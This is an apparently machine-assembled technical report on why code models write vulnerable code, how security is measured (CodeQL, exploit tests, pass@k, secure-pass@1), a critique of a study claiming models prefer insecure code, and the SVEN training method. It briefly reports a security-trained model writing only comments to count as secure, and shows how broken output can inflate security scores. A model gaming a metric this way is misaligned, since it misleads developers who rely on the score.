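# Training code models to prefer secure code: contrastive fine-tuning, DPO, RLHF and adversarial training

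## How code models come to write vulnerable code, and how it is scored

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from a plain-language description or from the opening lines of a program. Code models run inside assistants such as GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 76.7 percent of professional developers used AI tools or planned to. The programs these models write usually run, but many contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit to steal data, take over an account or stop a service. Researchers have tried to correct this by showing a model secure and insecure versions of the same program, or scoring its output for security, and then adjusting the model to make it more likely to write secure code.

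### How a code model learns

A code model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of the draw, the same request can produce a different program each time. The probability of a whole program *x* of *T* tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

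$$P(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

For a program of a few hundred tokens this product is tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which is a sum over the tokens. The usual training loss, as He and Vechev (2023) give it in *Large Language Models for Code*, is the negative of the log-probability. Each training step changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss on the training text, which makes that text more probable.

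The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) covers the pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of code models. In pretraining, developers apply the loss to a very large collection of public code and prose. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller set of requests and good answers. This raises the probability of those answers, but the loss has no term for answers the model should avoid.

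In preference training, the developer takes two answers to the same request, along with a judgment about which is better or a score for each. The developer then trains the model to shift probability from the worse answer to the better one. Reinforcement learning is one way to do this. The judgment may concern helpfulness, style or, as in this report, security. According to Morkonda and colleagues, some popular coding tools already use human ratings of security in this way.

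### A function and its fix

He and Vechev print a short example from the data on which they trained SVEN, their method for steering a code model toward secure output. It comes from a change that a programmer made to a real project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The function takes text that a user may have written and turns it into part of a web page. Before the change it read:

```python
async def html_content(self):
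    content = await self.content
    return markdown(content) if content else ''
```

The programmer changed only the middle line, which became:

```python
    content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)
```

The `markdown` call converts lightly formatted text into HTML, the language of web pages. In a cross-site scripting attack, a user submits a malicious script in place of ordinary text. The older function can pass the script through to the page, and the browser of anyone who opens the page will run it. `markupsafe.escape` replaces the characters that a browser would interpret as code with harmless equivalents, so visitors see the script as text.

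Cross-site scripting is CWE-79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of more than 400 categories of weakness that the organization MITRE maintains. It ranks first on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. CWE numbers identify types of mistake, unlike CVE numbers, which come from a separate register and each identify one known vulnerability in one piece of software.

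The two versions of `html_content` differ by a single call. Just after `content =`, a model continues with either `await` or the beginning of `markupsafe`. Suppose it gives `await` a probability of 0.70 and `markupsafe` 0.02. It will write 35 vulnerable functions for every safe one, even if it can explain cross-site scripting correctly when asked. Preference training aims to change the probabilities at such points.

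### Where the insecure habits come from

The pretraining loss falls when the model predicts what a programmer wrote, and it falls just as much when that code is vulnerable. Models trained on human developers' code have therefore learned vulnerable patterns from it, as *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) points out.

Researchers can partly count the vulnerable code in training sets. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined The Stack v2, a large public dataset for training code models that holds nearly 600 million distinct file versions. They matched each version to an archive covering almost all public open-source projects and checked whether anyone had later changed the file, and why. About 17 percent of the versions had newer ones, and 17 percent of those newer versions were bug fixes, so about 3 percent of the dataset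 was code that somebody had already repaired elsewhere. Even the cleaned and deduplicated edition contained files vulnerable to 6,947 known CVEs. Copying explains much of this, because a project that copies a file seldom receives the original project's later fixes.

These counts are rough. Jahanshahi and Mockus classed a file as buggy when the message for a later change contained words that indicated a fix, so they missed every flaw that nobody had noticed. They also found that 58 percent of the files had never changed after they were created, which suggests that few people ever used or checked them. Jahanshahi and Mockus consider it reasonable to assume that models reproduce flaws from their training data, but the counts do not measure how often this happens.

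Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 380,800 generated programs and found that the risk from the same weakness varies greatly between programming languages. One group of tasks required programs to load data in YAML, a structured text format, where an unsafe loader can let an attacker run code. Of the working Python programs, 80 percent had this weakness (CWE-502), most of them because they reused an unsafe loader that the prompt had imported. None of the working JavaScript programs had it, because the JavaScript loader is safe by default.

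Cross-site scripting shows the same dependence. In Python and Go, escaping takes one call, and Google's recent small models almost always include it. In C, the model must write the escaping function itself, and every working C program from Gemini 3.7 Flash on these tasks was vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models choose the shortest solution that the language or the prompt offers. That solution is presumably also the common one in public code, so it would be hard to tell whether models choose it because it is short or because it is common.

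### Static analyzers and exploit tests

Ordinary software tests do little to expose any of this. A test of `html_content` would supply a harmless comment and check that the right HTML came back, and both versions would pass. Functional tests cover the inputs that users are likely to send, so they tend to miss attacks that rely on inputs the program's author never considered. Morkonda and colleagues asked several tools for a function that returns an image by name. The functions from Google's Gemini and IBM's watsonx would have looked the same to someone who only wanted to see an image. But Gemini's code opened whatever file the visitor named, so a visitor could request the server's password file, while watsonx used a library call that only opens files inside the image folder.

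Security therefore has to be scored separately. A static analyzer looks for vulnerability patterns in code without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer and the one researchers in this field use most, converts a program into a database that records, among other things, how data flows through the program. A query then searches the database for dangerous flows, such as a visitor's input reaching a web page unescaped. Analyzers need few resources and can process thousands of programs, which also makes them convenient for training.

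Their rules, however, describe how insecure code tends to look, and the same mistake can take many forms. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined a CodeQL rule for careless checks of web addresses, which searches for three specific ways of comparing text. The rule caught two vulnerable programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. The paper also revisited CyberSecEval, an older benchmark whose creators had used an analyzer to collect 1,916 vulnerable code samples. When the same analyzer was rerun on the samples as they appear in the benchmark, often with parts missing, it flagged only 562.

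Missed vulnerabilities may be the larger problem. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a check of Copilot's output by the creators of SecurityEval, another benchmark. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46 percent of the programs, while manual inspection found it in 73.84 percent, so CodeQL missed about three quarters of the insecure programs.

An exploit test runs the program and attempts an attack. For `html_content`, it would submit a script and check whether the script came back unchanged. Peng and colleagues built their benchmark, CWEval, on such tests. Depending on the weakness, a test may measure how long the program runs, whether it reads memory outside its bounds, or whether a database is still intact afterwards. For each of the 119 tasks, they also wrote a secure program and at least one insecure program, all of which pass the functional tests. This shows that the functional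 tests don't distinguish secure programs from insecure ones, and that a program can be secure without losing any required function.

A program that passes an exploit test may still be vulnerable to a different attack. These benchmarks also stay small because someone must write a test for each task. Still, exploit tests are better evidence for comparing models than analyzer warnings, because a program that fails one has a demonstrated vulnerability, which a warning alone does not establish.

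### Three measures

Early studies of secure code generation reported a security rate, the share of generated programs in which the judge found no vulnerability. Fu and colleagues showed that this rate can mislead. Before calculating it, He and Vechev removed duplicates and programs that did not compile. A model that wrote nine identical vulnerable programs and one secure one would therefore score 50 percent, although a developer would receive secure code only one time in ten. The rate also did not measure whether the code did what was asked. Fu and colleagues found that, when asked for code to ping a web address, a model trained with SVEN wrote only comments, which counted as secure because comments have no vulnerabilities.

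The standard measure of working code is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes the functional tests. An evaluator generates *n* programs for a task, counts the *c* that pass, computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and averages over all tasks. The fraction is the probability that *k* programs drawn from the *n* include none that works. For a single attempt the formula reduces to *c/n*, so pass@1 is simply the share of programs that work.

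Fu and colleagues added two measures. Secure-pass@1 uses the same formula but counts only the programs that pass both the functional tests and the security check. The other, written secure@1 with the subscript "pass", is the share of working programs that are also secure.

The share of programs that pass a security analyzer can be much higher than the share that both pass and run. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for one task. The analyzer passes 60, but 40 of those do not run, so a model scored as "60 percent secure" has written only 20 programs that somebody could use safely. Of the 40 flagged programs, 30 work. Now suppose the developer trains the model for security, and it learns to write more empty or broken programs. The analyzer passes 90, but 70 of those do not run, and 5 of the 10 flagged programs work. The score has risen to 90 percent, but the number of programs that somebody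 could use safely is still 20.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 60% | 90% |
| pass@1 | 50% | 25% |
| Secure-pass@1 | 20% | 20% |
| Security among working programs | 40% | 80% |

The security rate has risen by half and security among working programs has doubled, but the developer has no more usable secure programs than before and half as many working ones. Security among working programs is a fair measure of how far to trust code that runs. When used to measure progress, it should be reported with pass@1, because a model can raise it by breaking insecure programs as well as by repairing them. Breaking programs cannot raise secure-pass@1. Later re-tests that required working code found that several published gains were inflated.

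Researchers still report the older rate. *SEEK* (2026), a paper on retrieving security knowledge for code models, lists it alongside the other three and notes that it ignores whether the code works. The paper also shows why readers should check how security was judged. CodeGuard+, the benchmark for which Fu and colleagues devised their measures, uses CodeQL, while CWEval uses an exploit test, so equal values of secure-pass@1 on the two benchmarks can mean different things.

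### The gap in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since the first of these studies. In October 2026 Santos de Moura and colleagues published the broadest test so far of whether the models' code has also become more secure. They ran 32 models from seven families through CWEval, taking three successive releases of each family's flagship and, where one existed, a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI and Google keep their models' weights private; the other five families are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks, which cover 31 CWE types in five languages. The prompts described the task without mentioning security.

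A model's pass@1 is the share of its programs that work, and its secure-pass@1 is the share that work and also withstand the attack. The gap between the two is the share of programs that run correctly on the tests but are open to attack. Among the newest flagships, this gap ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how much each family's gap has changed since its first tested flagship.

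| Family | First and newest flagship tested | Change at the middle release | Change at the newest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.205 | −0.175 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −0.011 (n.s.) | −0.094 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | +0.010 (n.s.) | −0.056 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | +0.005 (n.s.) | −0.050 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −0.014 (n.s.) | −0.046 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.005 (n.s.) | −0.037 |
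| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.065 | −0.027 (n.s.) |

*A negative number means a narrower gap; "n.s." marks a change that is not statistically significant.*

Six of the seven families narrowed the gap significantly on a single attempt. Google's models did so only when they had 50 attempts and one secure success was enough. No family closed the gap. The periods covered range from about half a year for MiniMax to two years for Google and OpenAI, so the table does not show which family improved fastest.

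Google's models improved, but the gap between the share of their programs that worked and the share that were also secure barely changed. The share that worked rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and the share that also withstood the attack rose by about as much. By subtraction, about 66 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs are both working and secure, and roughly three in ten of its working programs are not secure. OpenAI's gap fell from 0.30 to 0.13, but all of that drop had happened by GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol does slightly worse than its predecessor.

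An earlier study, *Smarter, but Not Safer* by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, was more pessimistic. It tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same benchmark and found that the gap narrowed modestly in the two proprietary families but not in Llama, the only open-weight one. The later study included five other open-weight families, and the gap narrowed in all of them, so the division between proprietary and open-weight models largely disappears. Its estimates are also steadier because it sampled 100 programs per task rather than 10.

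Both results may make the newer models look better than they are. CWEval has been public since January 2025, so its tasks may have entered their training data. Its prompts are also unusually clear. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models vague or incomplete requests of the kind developers often write, and judged more than 56 percent of each model's output vulnerable. They used analyzers and expert review but did not check whether the code worked, so their figure measures security alone, as the security rates do, and can't be compared directly with a gap of 0.13 or 0.28.

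The averages also hide large differences between weaknesses. On cross-site scripting, none of the working programs from OpenAI's newest flagship were vulnerable, while the vulnerable share stayed at the maximum across Qwen's models. Some newer models do worse than older ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, is less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely.

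Nearly every model failed to prevent two weaknesses. One is log injection (CWE-117), where a line break in a visitor's message lets an attacker forge an entry in a program's log. The other is HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), where line breaks in a header let an attacker control the rest of a web server's reply. To prevent either weakness, the program must take the extra step of removing the line breaks. GPT-5 did remove them in more than half of its working programs for CWE-113. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that vendors add examples of both weaknesses to their training data.

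## What it means for a model to prefer insecure code

The scores so far are based on the code that models write. A model also assigns a probability to any given program, including one it would never write, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Saying that a model "prefers" insecure code means only that it gives the vulnerable version the higher probability, and doesn't imply a wish or intention.

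Melo, Reis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 2,516 pairs of vulnerable and patched code in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* They started with 11,205 commits (recorded changes to a software project) that repaired known vulnerabilities, and kept only the repairs made entirely by one commit to one file. They then dropped every CWE category with fewer than 30 examples, which left 25 categories. Cross-site scripting is the largest, with 390 pairs. They released the pairs as *DeltaSecommits*.

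Six base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters scored the pairs: two sizes of CodeLlama, two sizes of StarCoder2, DeepSeek-Coder and Mellum. Base models have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Each model scored only the changed lines and a few lines around them.

Melo and colleagues conclude that the models are biased toward insecure code in about 92 percent of cases. They recommend contrastive fine-tuning, DPO, RLHF and adversarial training as remedies, but they did not test any of them.

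### Perplexity, log-probability and entropy

The study compares the two versions of each pair in three ways. Perplexity measures how predictable a piece of code is per token. For code *x* of *T* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and Melo and colleagues call this "fluency".

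For "preference" they use the log-probability of the whole piece, which is the same sum without the division by *T*. They put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning two scores into the chance that one beats the other:

$$L_{BT}=\log\left(1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(\log P_{\text{secure}}-\log P_{\text{vuln}})\right)\right)$$

With β set to 1, as in the study, this loss is close to zero when the secure version is much more likely than the vulnerable one. When the vulnerable version is much more likely, the loss is almost exactly the difference between the two log-probabilities.

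The last measure is entropy, averaged over the positions in the code:

$$H(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[-\sum_{v}P(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\log P(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right]$$

Here *v* runs over every token the model could write next. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, even if the token that actually follows isn't one of them. It indicates how sure the model is as it reads, so it is only indirect evidence of which version the model favors.

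| Measure | Pairs in which the secure version wins, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 15–16% |
| Perplexity | 73–76% |
| Entropy | 72–76% |
| All three | 8–9% |

The 92 percent is the share of pairs in which the secure version loses on at least one of the three measures. Even for a model with no preference, that share would be 87.5 percent if the measures were independent coin tosses. The study's argument depends on the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version has the higher log-probability, which is about 84 percent.

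Melo and colleagues infer from this result that models will write vulnerable code. The inference holds only if the summed log-probability reflects something about security, rather than some other difference between the two versions, and if the model writes whichever version has the higher sum. Melo and colleagues also extend their warning to Copilot and ChatGPT, which assumes that the result for six base models holds for commercial assistants too.

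### Patches are longer

A security fix usually adds code, such as a bounds check or a call that escapes a string. In this dataset, the patched versions are longer by an average of 71 tokens for StarCoder2, 75 for DeepSeek-Coder, 79 for CodeLlama and 136 for Mellum, which tokenizes text differently. Each added token multiplies the sequence's probability by a number below one, so the sum of log-probabilities falls as the code gets longer, even if the added tokens are only comments.

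The study's own results show how much this matters. Perplexity and summed log-probability are the same quantity, apart from the length:

$$\log P(x)=-T\,\log\text{PPL}(x)$$

Suppose the vulnerable version has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 2.0, and the patched version has 140 tokens and a perplexity of 1.8. The patched version is more predictable per token, but its total log-probability is −82.3, compared with −69.3 for the vulnerable version, so it is about 400,000 times less probable as a whole.

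A secure version with lower perplexity than its vulnerable counterpart can have a lower summed log-probability only if it is longer. Melo and colleagues report this result in about 60 percent of all pairs, with entropy also favoring the secure version. If the two versions in those pairs were equally long and their perplexities were unchanged, the secure version would have the higher sum. Length therefore determines the outcome in roughly seven out of ten of the pairs where the vulnerable version has the higher sum.

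The size of the losses fits this explanation. For the larger CodeLlama, the Bradley-Terry loss averages about 50 across the 12 most prominent weaknesses. If each of the 79 additional tokens had a typical probability of 0.53, they would account for the entire loss. Mellum has the largest difference in length and also the highest average loss.

Melo and colleagues checked for a length effect and reported that length does not explain the result. For each pair, they recorded how many tokens the patch added and whether the model preferred the secure version. For the smaller CodeLlama, the correlation between the two was −0.078, and the effect was not significant in a logistic regression (p = 0.595).

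This check can miss a length effect. In an invented set of 100 pairs, the shorter version always wins. The fix removes 10 tokens in 15 pairs, adds 20 in 84, and adds 6,400 in one, so the average fix adds 79 tokens, as it does for CodeLlama. Yet the correlation between added length and the fix winning is only −0.06, because a fix that adds 6,400 tokens counts as the same loss as one that adds 20. A few extreme patches can similarly weaken the effect estimated by a logistic regression. The two reported figures are also hard to reconcile, since a correlation of −0.078 over 2,516 pairs would normally be statistically significant. Comparing pairs of equal length, or looking at the pairs in which the fix made the code shorter, would have been a better check, but the study reports neither.

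Melo and colleagues deliberately kept the sum, arguing that dividing by length would hide a penalty that longer secure patches actually incur. This is a fair point about the probability of one exact text, but it means the finding is largely about patch length.

Dividing by length can also introduce bias. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) studied multiple-choice tests that rank answers by log-probability and found that the division often over-corrects and favors longer answers. One reason is that later tokens tend to be easier to predict because more text precedes them, a pattern that *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) traces back to work from 1951. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect with GPT-2 on sentences from Wikipedia. Two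 sentences had perplexities of 77 and 188 when scored separately, and 61 when joined. Repeating the last few words of a text also lowered its perplexity, and a patch often repeats variable names from the lines around it. Perplexity was fairly stable above 100 tokens, so the distortion may be small for longer pieces of code. Still, the secure version's lower perplexity in three quarters of pairs is poor evidence that the models favor security.

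Because the two measures are biased in opposite directions when a patch adds tokens, the pairs where they agree are the most informative. The study's breakdown implies that both measures favor the vulnerable version in 14 to 20 percent of pairs and the secure version in 8 to 14 percent. This is a modest preference for vulnerable code, and the measures do not agree on most pairs.

Length also complicates comparisons between weaknesses. Melo and colleagues write that the models are more reliable on injection flaws, such as SQL injection (CWE-89), than on memory errors. But in their chart, SQL injection has one of the three highest average losses for every model. Perplexity strongly favors the secure version on the same weakness, so the high losses may be due to long patches.

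### The NumPy pair

The example that Melo and colleagues print avoids the length problem. It comes from NumPy, a Python library for working with arrays of numbers. A function written in C builds a new array, and NumPy allows an array at most 32 dimensions. The vulnerable version checks this limit too late:

```c
if (descr->subarray) { /* handle subarray */ return ret; }
if ((unsigned int)nd > (unsigned int)NPY_MAXDIMS) { return NULL; }
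```

The patched version reverses the two steps, so the function rejects an array with too many dimensions before it does anything else. DeepSeek-Coder assigns the vulnerable version a log-probability of −300.22 and a perplexity of 4.98, and the patched version −305.13 and 5.11. Dividing the magnitude of each log-probability by the logarithm of its perplexity gives a length of about 187 tokens for both versions.

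Length therefore doesn't affect this comparison. The difference of 4.91 means the vulnerable version is *e*^4.91, or about 135, times as likely as the patched one, but the patched version's probability is only 2.6 percent lower per token on average. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is 4.9, a tenth of the average for the larger CodeLlama. This is consistent with the idea that length inflates the averages, though one pair can't show what a set of equal-length pairs would.

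The pair is also unusual because perplexity and log-probability favor the vulnerable version while entropy favors the patched one, which happens in fewer than 6 percent of pairs. It is unclear whether the older code was insecure in practice. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) marks the flaw as disputed. According to its *CVE-2021-33430 Detail*, the vendor does not consider it a vulnerability, because anyone able to trigger it could most likely already crash the program by exhausting its memory. In this pair, the model may prefer one ordinary arrangement of the code over another.

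### The likelier program and the written program

In greedy decoding, a model takes the most likely token at each step. It never compares whole programs, so it may write the secure version even when the vulnerable version has the higher total probability, contrary to what Melo and colleagues say.

Suppose a model is at a point where a function can either check its input or return a result directly. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to `if`, which begins the check, and 0.4 to `return`. The rest of the program after `return` has a probability of 0.9, so the vulnerable program has a total probability of 0.36. The check takes 20 more tokens at 0.9 each, so the secure program has a total probability of about 0.07. The vulnerable program is about five times more likely, but greedy decoding picks `if` and writes the secure one.

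Research on machine translation has documented this conflict. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes an example model that gives an empty translation a higher total score than the correct one, although greedy decoding still returns a non-empty translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for an English-German model's highest-scoring output for every sentence in a test set. For more than half of the sentences, that output was the empty translation. The system was usable only because ordinary decoding usually missed it.

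Most assistants draw tokens at random, which makes the comparison between two texts reflect even less closely what a developer sees. In the invented example, the model begins a check 60 percent of the time. Only 7 percent of its programs contain that exact check, but others may use a different variable name or error message and be just as safe. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the same problem with answers such as "computer" and "PC", which share a meaning and split its probability between them. Longer code can usually be written in more ways, so comparing two exact texts is likely to understate how often the model writes something secure.

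In the NumPy pair, a log-probability of −300 means that the model would write that exact text about once in 10^130 attempts. The patched text is 135 times less likely, and no developer will ever see either one by chance. To find out how often the model puts the check first, a researcher has to generate many programs and count the ones that do. Melo and colleagues generated no programs and left the effect of decoding settings to future work.

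Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, measured both the models' probabilities and their output. They used 16,899 one-statement bugs from Java projects, mostly ordinary errors rather than security flaws. The researchers gave each model the code before the faulty statement and scored only the tokens of the buggy or the fixed statement. This comparison is cleaner than scoring a whole patch, and the two statements differ little in length.

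Even so, the preferred version depended on the measure. The table gives the results for StarCoder2-7B, divided by what its training data contained.

| Measure | Fix favored, neither version in the data | Fix favored, only the bug in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 76% | 78% |
| Perplexity | 57% | 44% |
| Arithmetic mean of the token probabilities | 54% | 38% |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues then had the models complete each statement five times. The completions matched the bug far more often than the fix, even where the least-likely-token measure favored the fix. So base models may well lean toward writing flawed code, as Melo and colleagues suspect. The comparison probably exaggerates this tendency, though, because it counted only exact matches. Fixes tend to be longer, which makes them harder to match exactly, and a correct statement with different wording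 counted as neither.

### From base models to assistants

Melo and colleagues chose base models because they wanted to isolate what models learn in pretraining, and because commercial systems seldom provide access to token probabilities. Their results therefore don't show how far later training has already changed those probabilities. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison on an open-weight base model and its instruction-tuned version, since token probabilities are available for both.

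Some indirect evidence suggests that the two would differ. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested whether models can tell a vulnerable function from its patched version when shown one function at a time. The score was the share of pairs a model got right minus the share it got backwards. The base version of Qwen3-8B scored −0.02, no better than guessing, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.12. The test measures how well models recognize flaws, so it doesn't establish that the instruction-tuned model writes safer code.

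The six models are also small, and the papers that introduced them date from 2023 to 2025. On CWEval, newer assistants write vulnerable code far less often than 84 percent of the time. For example, about three in ten of Gemini 3.1 Pro's working programs were insecure. A base model's score on a pair of patches cannot replace measuring how often an assistant's working programs are insecure.

### Preference and ignorance

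A model may give a secure fix a low probability because it has never learned the fix, or because it has learned it but usually writes something else. If the model already knows the fix, training can shift probability toward it, but a model that doesn't know the fix needs examples first.

One way to distinguish preference from ignorance is to give a model insecure code and ask for a repair. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns that Separate Human* (2026) reports that the strongest model tested repaired 90 percent of its cases. Models did best where one standard replacement exists, such as a parameterized query in place of a SQL command built by joining text. They did worst where the repair meant adding a missing check, for example on a file path or on the address a page redirects to. So when a model writes an injectable SQL query, the problem is probably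 preference, which fits the wider finding that models can state security rules they fail to apply. A missing path check is more likely to involve some ignorance as well.

Models look worse when they are asked to judge code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, a model scored on a pair only if it flagged the vulnerable function and cleared the patched one. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for 17.7 percent of pairs and GPT-5.2 for 11.1 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-5.2 scored low mostly because it flagged both functions in 82 percent of pairs. The models usually gave both functions the same verdict, which suggests that they were reacting to the code the functions share.

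Yet the models' internal activity held some information about which code was vulnerable. For six open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes the code. On pairs of equal length, the probe ranked the vulnerable function as riskier 78 percent of the time, while the models' own verdicts were at or only slightly above chance. A model may not use the information that a probe extracts from it. The probe also responded to code that patches add, so it may detect that a check is present without capturing why the check matters.

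A model can therefore repair a flaw on request, fail to notice it in a review, and write it again in the next program. Repair, review and generation each need a separate test, and none of them can be inferred from the probability the model assigns to one patch.

### What each kind of training changes

Contrastive training on vulnerable and fixed code mostly acts at the point where the two versions diverge. In the `html_content` example, this is where the model generates either `await` or `markupsafe`. Raising the probability of `markupsafe` there changes what the model writes, no matter how long the rest of the function is. The effect is local, but the training has to generalize to functions that look different.

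DPO uses the summed log-probabilities of two complete answers, the same quantity that Melo and colleagues measured, but it counts only how far training has moved each sum from its value in the reference model. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the patched NumPy code by 3 relative to that of the vulnerable code. The patched version now ranks higher by DPO's measure, even though the model is still almost seven times as likely to generate the vulnerable one. Because DPO uses sums, it also has the length problem, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier work documenting length bias in both DPO and the reward models used for RLHF.

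Reinforcement learning changes how often a model outputs secure code. The model generates programs, a reward model or a security check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A secure program counts as secure however it is written, which avoids the problem of comparing two fixed texts. But if the model never produces a secure program for some task, there is nothing to reward, so this training depends on the model already being able to write one.

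In adversarial training, developers search for prompts or surrounding code that lead the current model to write a vulnerable program, and then train it to prefer secure code in those cases. The aim is to reduce how often the model fails under the conditions where it does worst. That failure rate can stay high even when most of the model's output is secure.

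## Contrastive training on vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code

Contrastive training uses pairs such as the two versions of `html_content`, but researchers use the term for three different comparisons. SVEN attaches either a "secure" or a "vulnerable" set of extra inputs to one model and compares the probability of the same token under each. SafeCoder has no such inputs and instead raises the probability of tokens from the fixed version and lowers that of tokens from the vulnerable one. DeepGuard trains a small network to score whole programs for security and compares the scores of the two versions. All three trained on the 803 pairs of functions that He and Vechev selected by hand from GitHub fixes, and SafeCoder added 465 more.

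### Two prefixes for a frozen model

SVEN (2023) trains two prefixes, one secure and one vulnerable, and leaves all of the original model's weights unchanged. Each prefix is a short run of learned vectors, and the user attaches one of the two in front of the prompt. A language model computes each new token using internal vectors it keeps for the earlier ones, so the prefix acts like text that came before the prompt. For CodeGen-2.7B, the main model in the study, each prefix has eight positions and amounts to about 0.1 percent of the model's size.

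He and Vechev reasoned that the code a fix changes decides whether the program is secure, while the rest is neutral. They gave each token a mask value *m*, which is 1 if the fix changed the token and 0 otherwise. On changed tokens they applied the usual training loss, computed with the prefix *c* that matches the program:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM}=-\sum_{t} m_t\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)$$

Here *x*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for all the tokens before *x*<sub>*t*</sub>. The contrastive term compares the matching prefix with the opposite one, written *c̄*:

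$$\mathcal{L}_{CT}=-\sum_{t} m_t\log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)}{P(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)+P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\bar c)}$$

In the fixed version of `html_content`, the mask covers the new call to `markupsafe.escape`. Suppose the model initially gives `markupsafe` a probability of 0.02 with either prefix, as in the earlier example. The table tracks the two losses for that token.

| Stage | `markupsafe`, secure prefix | `markupsafe`, vulnerable prefix | Usual loss | Contrastive loss |
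|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| Only the vulnerable prefix has changed | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 3.91 | 0.01 |
| Both have changed | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

In the middle row the contrastive loss is almost zero, but a user with the secure prefix would still get the escaping call only 2 percent of the time. The contrastive loss depends only on the ratio of the call's probabilities under the two prefixes, so SVEN also needs the usual loss to raise the call's probability under the secure prefix.

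Training on the vulnerable version of the function makes `await` more likely under the vulnerable prefix, and the contrastive term makes it less likely under the secure prefix. This requires a mask on the vulnerable code, but a character-by-character comparison marks nothing in that version because the fix to `html_content` only inserted characters. He and Vechev therefore masked whole changed lines in vulnerable programs and only the changed characters in secure ones, which worked better than using either kind of mask for both.

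On unchanged tokens, a third term keeps the model close to its original behavior. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL}=\sum_{t}(1-m_t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t},c)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose the original model gives `markdown` a probability of 0.6 after `return`. If we treat all other tokens as one token with probability 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.02 when a prefix lowers `markdown` to 0.5, and 0.55 when it lowers `markdown` to 0.1. Training minimizes the sum of the three terms, with a weight of 4 on the contrastive term and, for CodeGen-2.7B, 1.6 on the KL term.

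He and Vechev tested the prefixes on 18 unfinished programs covering nine weaknesses. They had the model complete each program 25 times, checked the results with CodeQL, and repeated the procedure ten times. CodeGen-2.7B had a security rate of 59.1 percent without a prefix, 92.3 percent with the secure prefix and 36.8 percent with the vulnerable one.

One of the programs greets a visitor by name on a web page, which risks the same cross-site scripting flaw as `html_content`. Excluding duplicates and programs that did not parse, the original model produced an average of 17.8 programs, of which 4.9 were secure. The average was 13.7 with the secure prefix, all of them secure, and 10.9 with the vulnerable prefix, none of them secure. The secure share rose from zero to about half in a task that requires a check for failed memory allocation, but fell by 11.3 percentage points in one involving memory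 that the program has already released.

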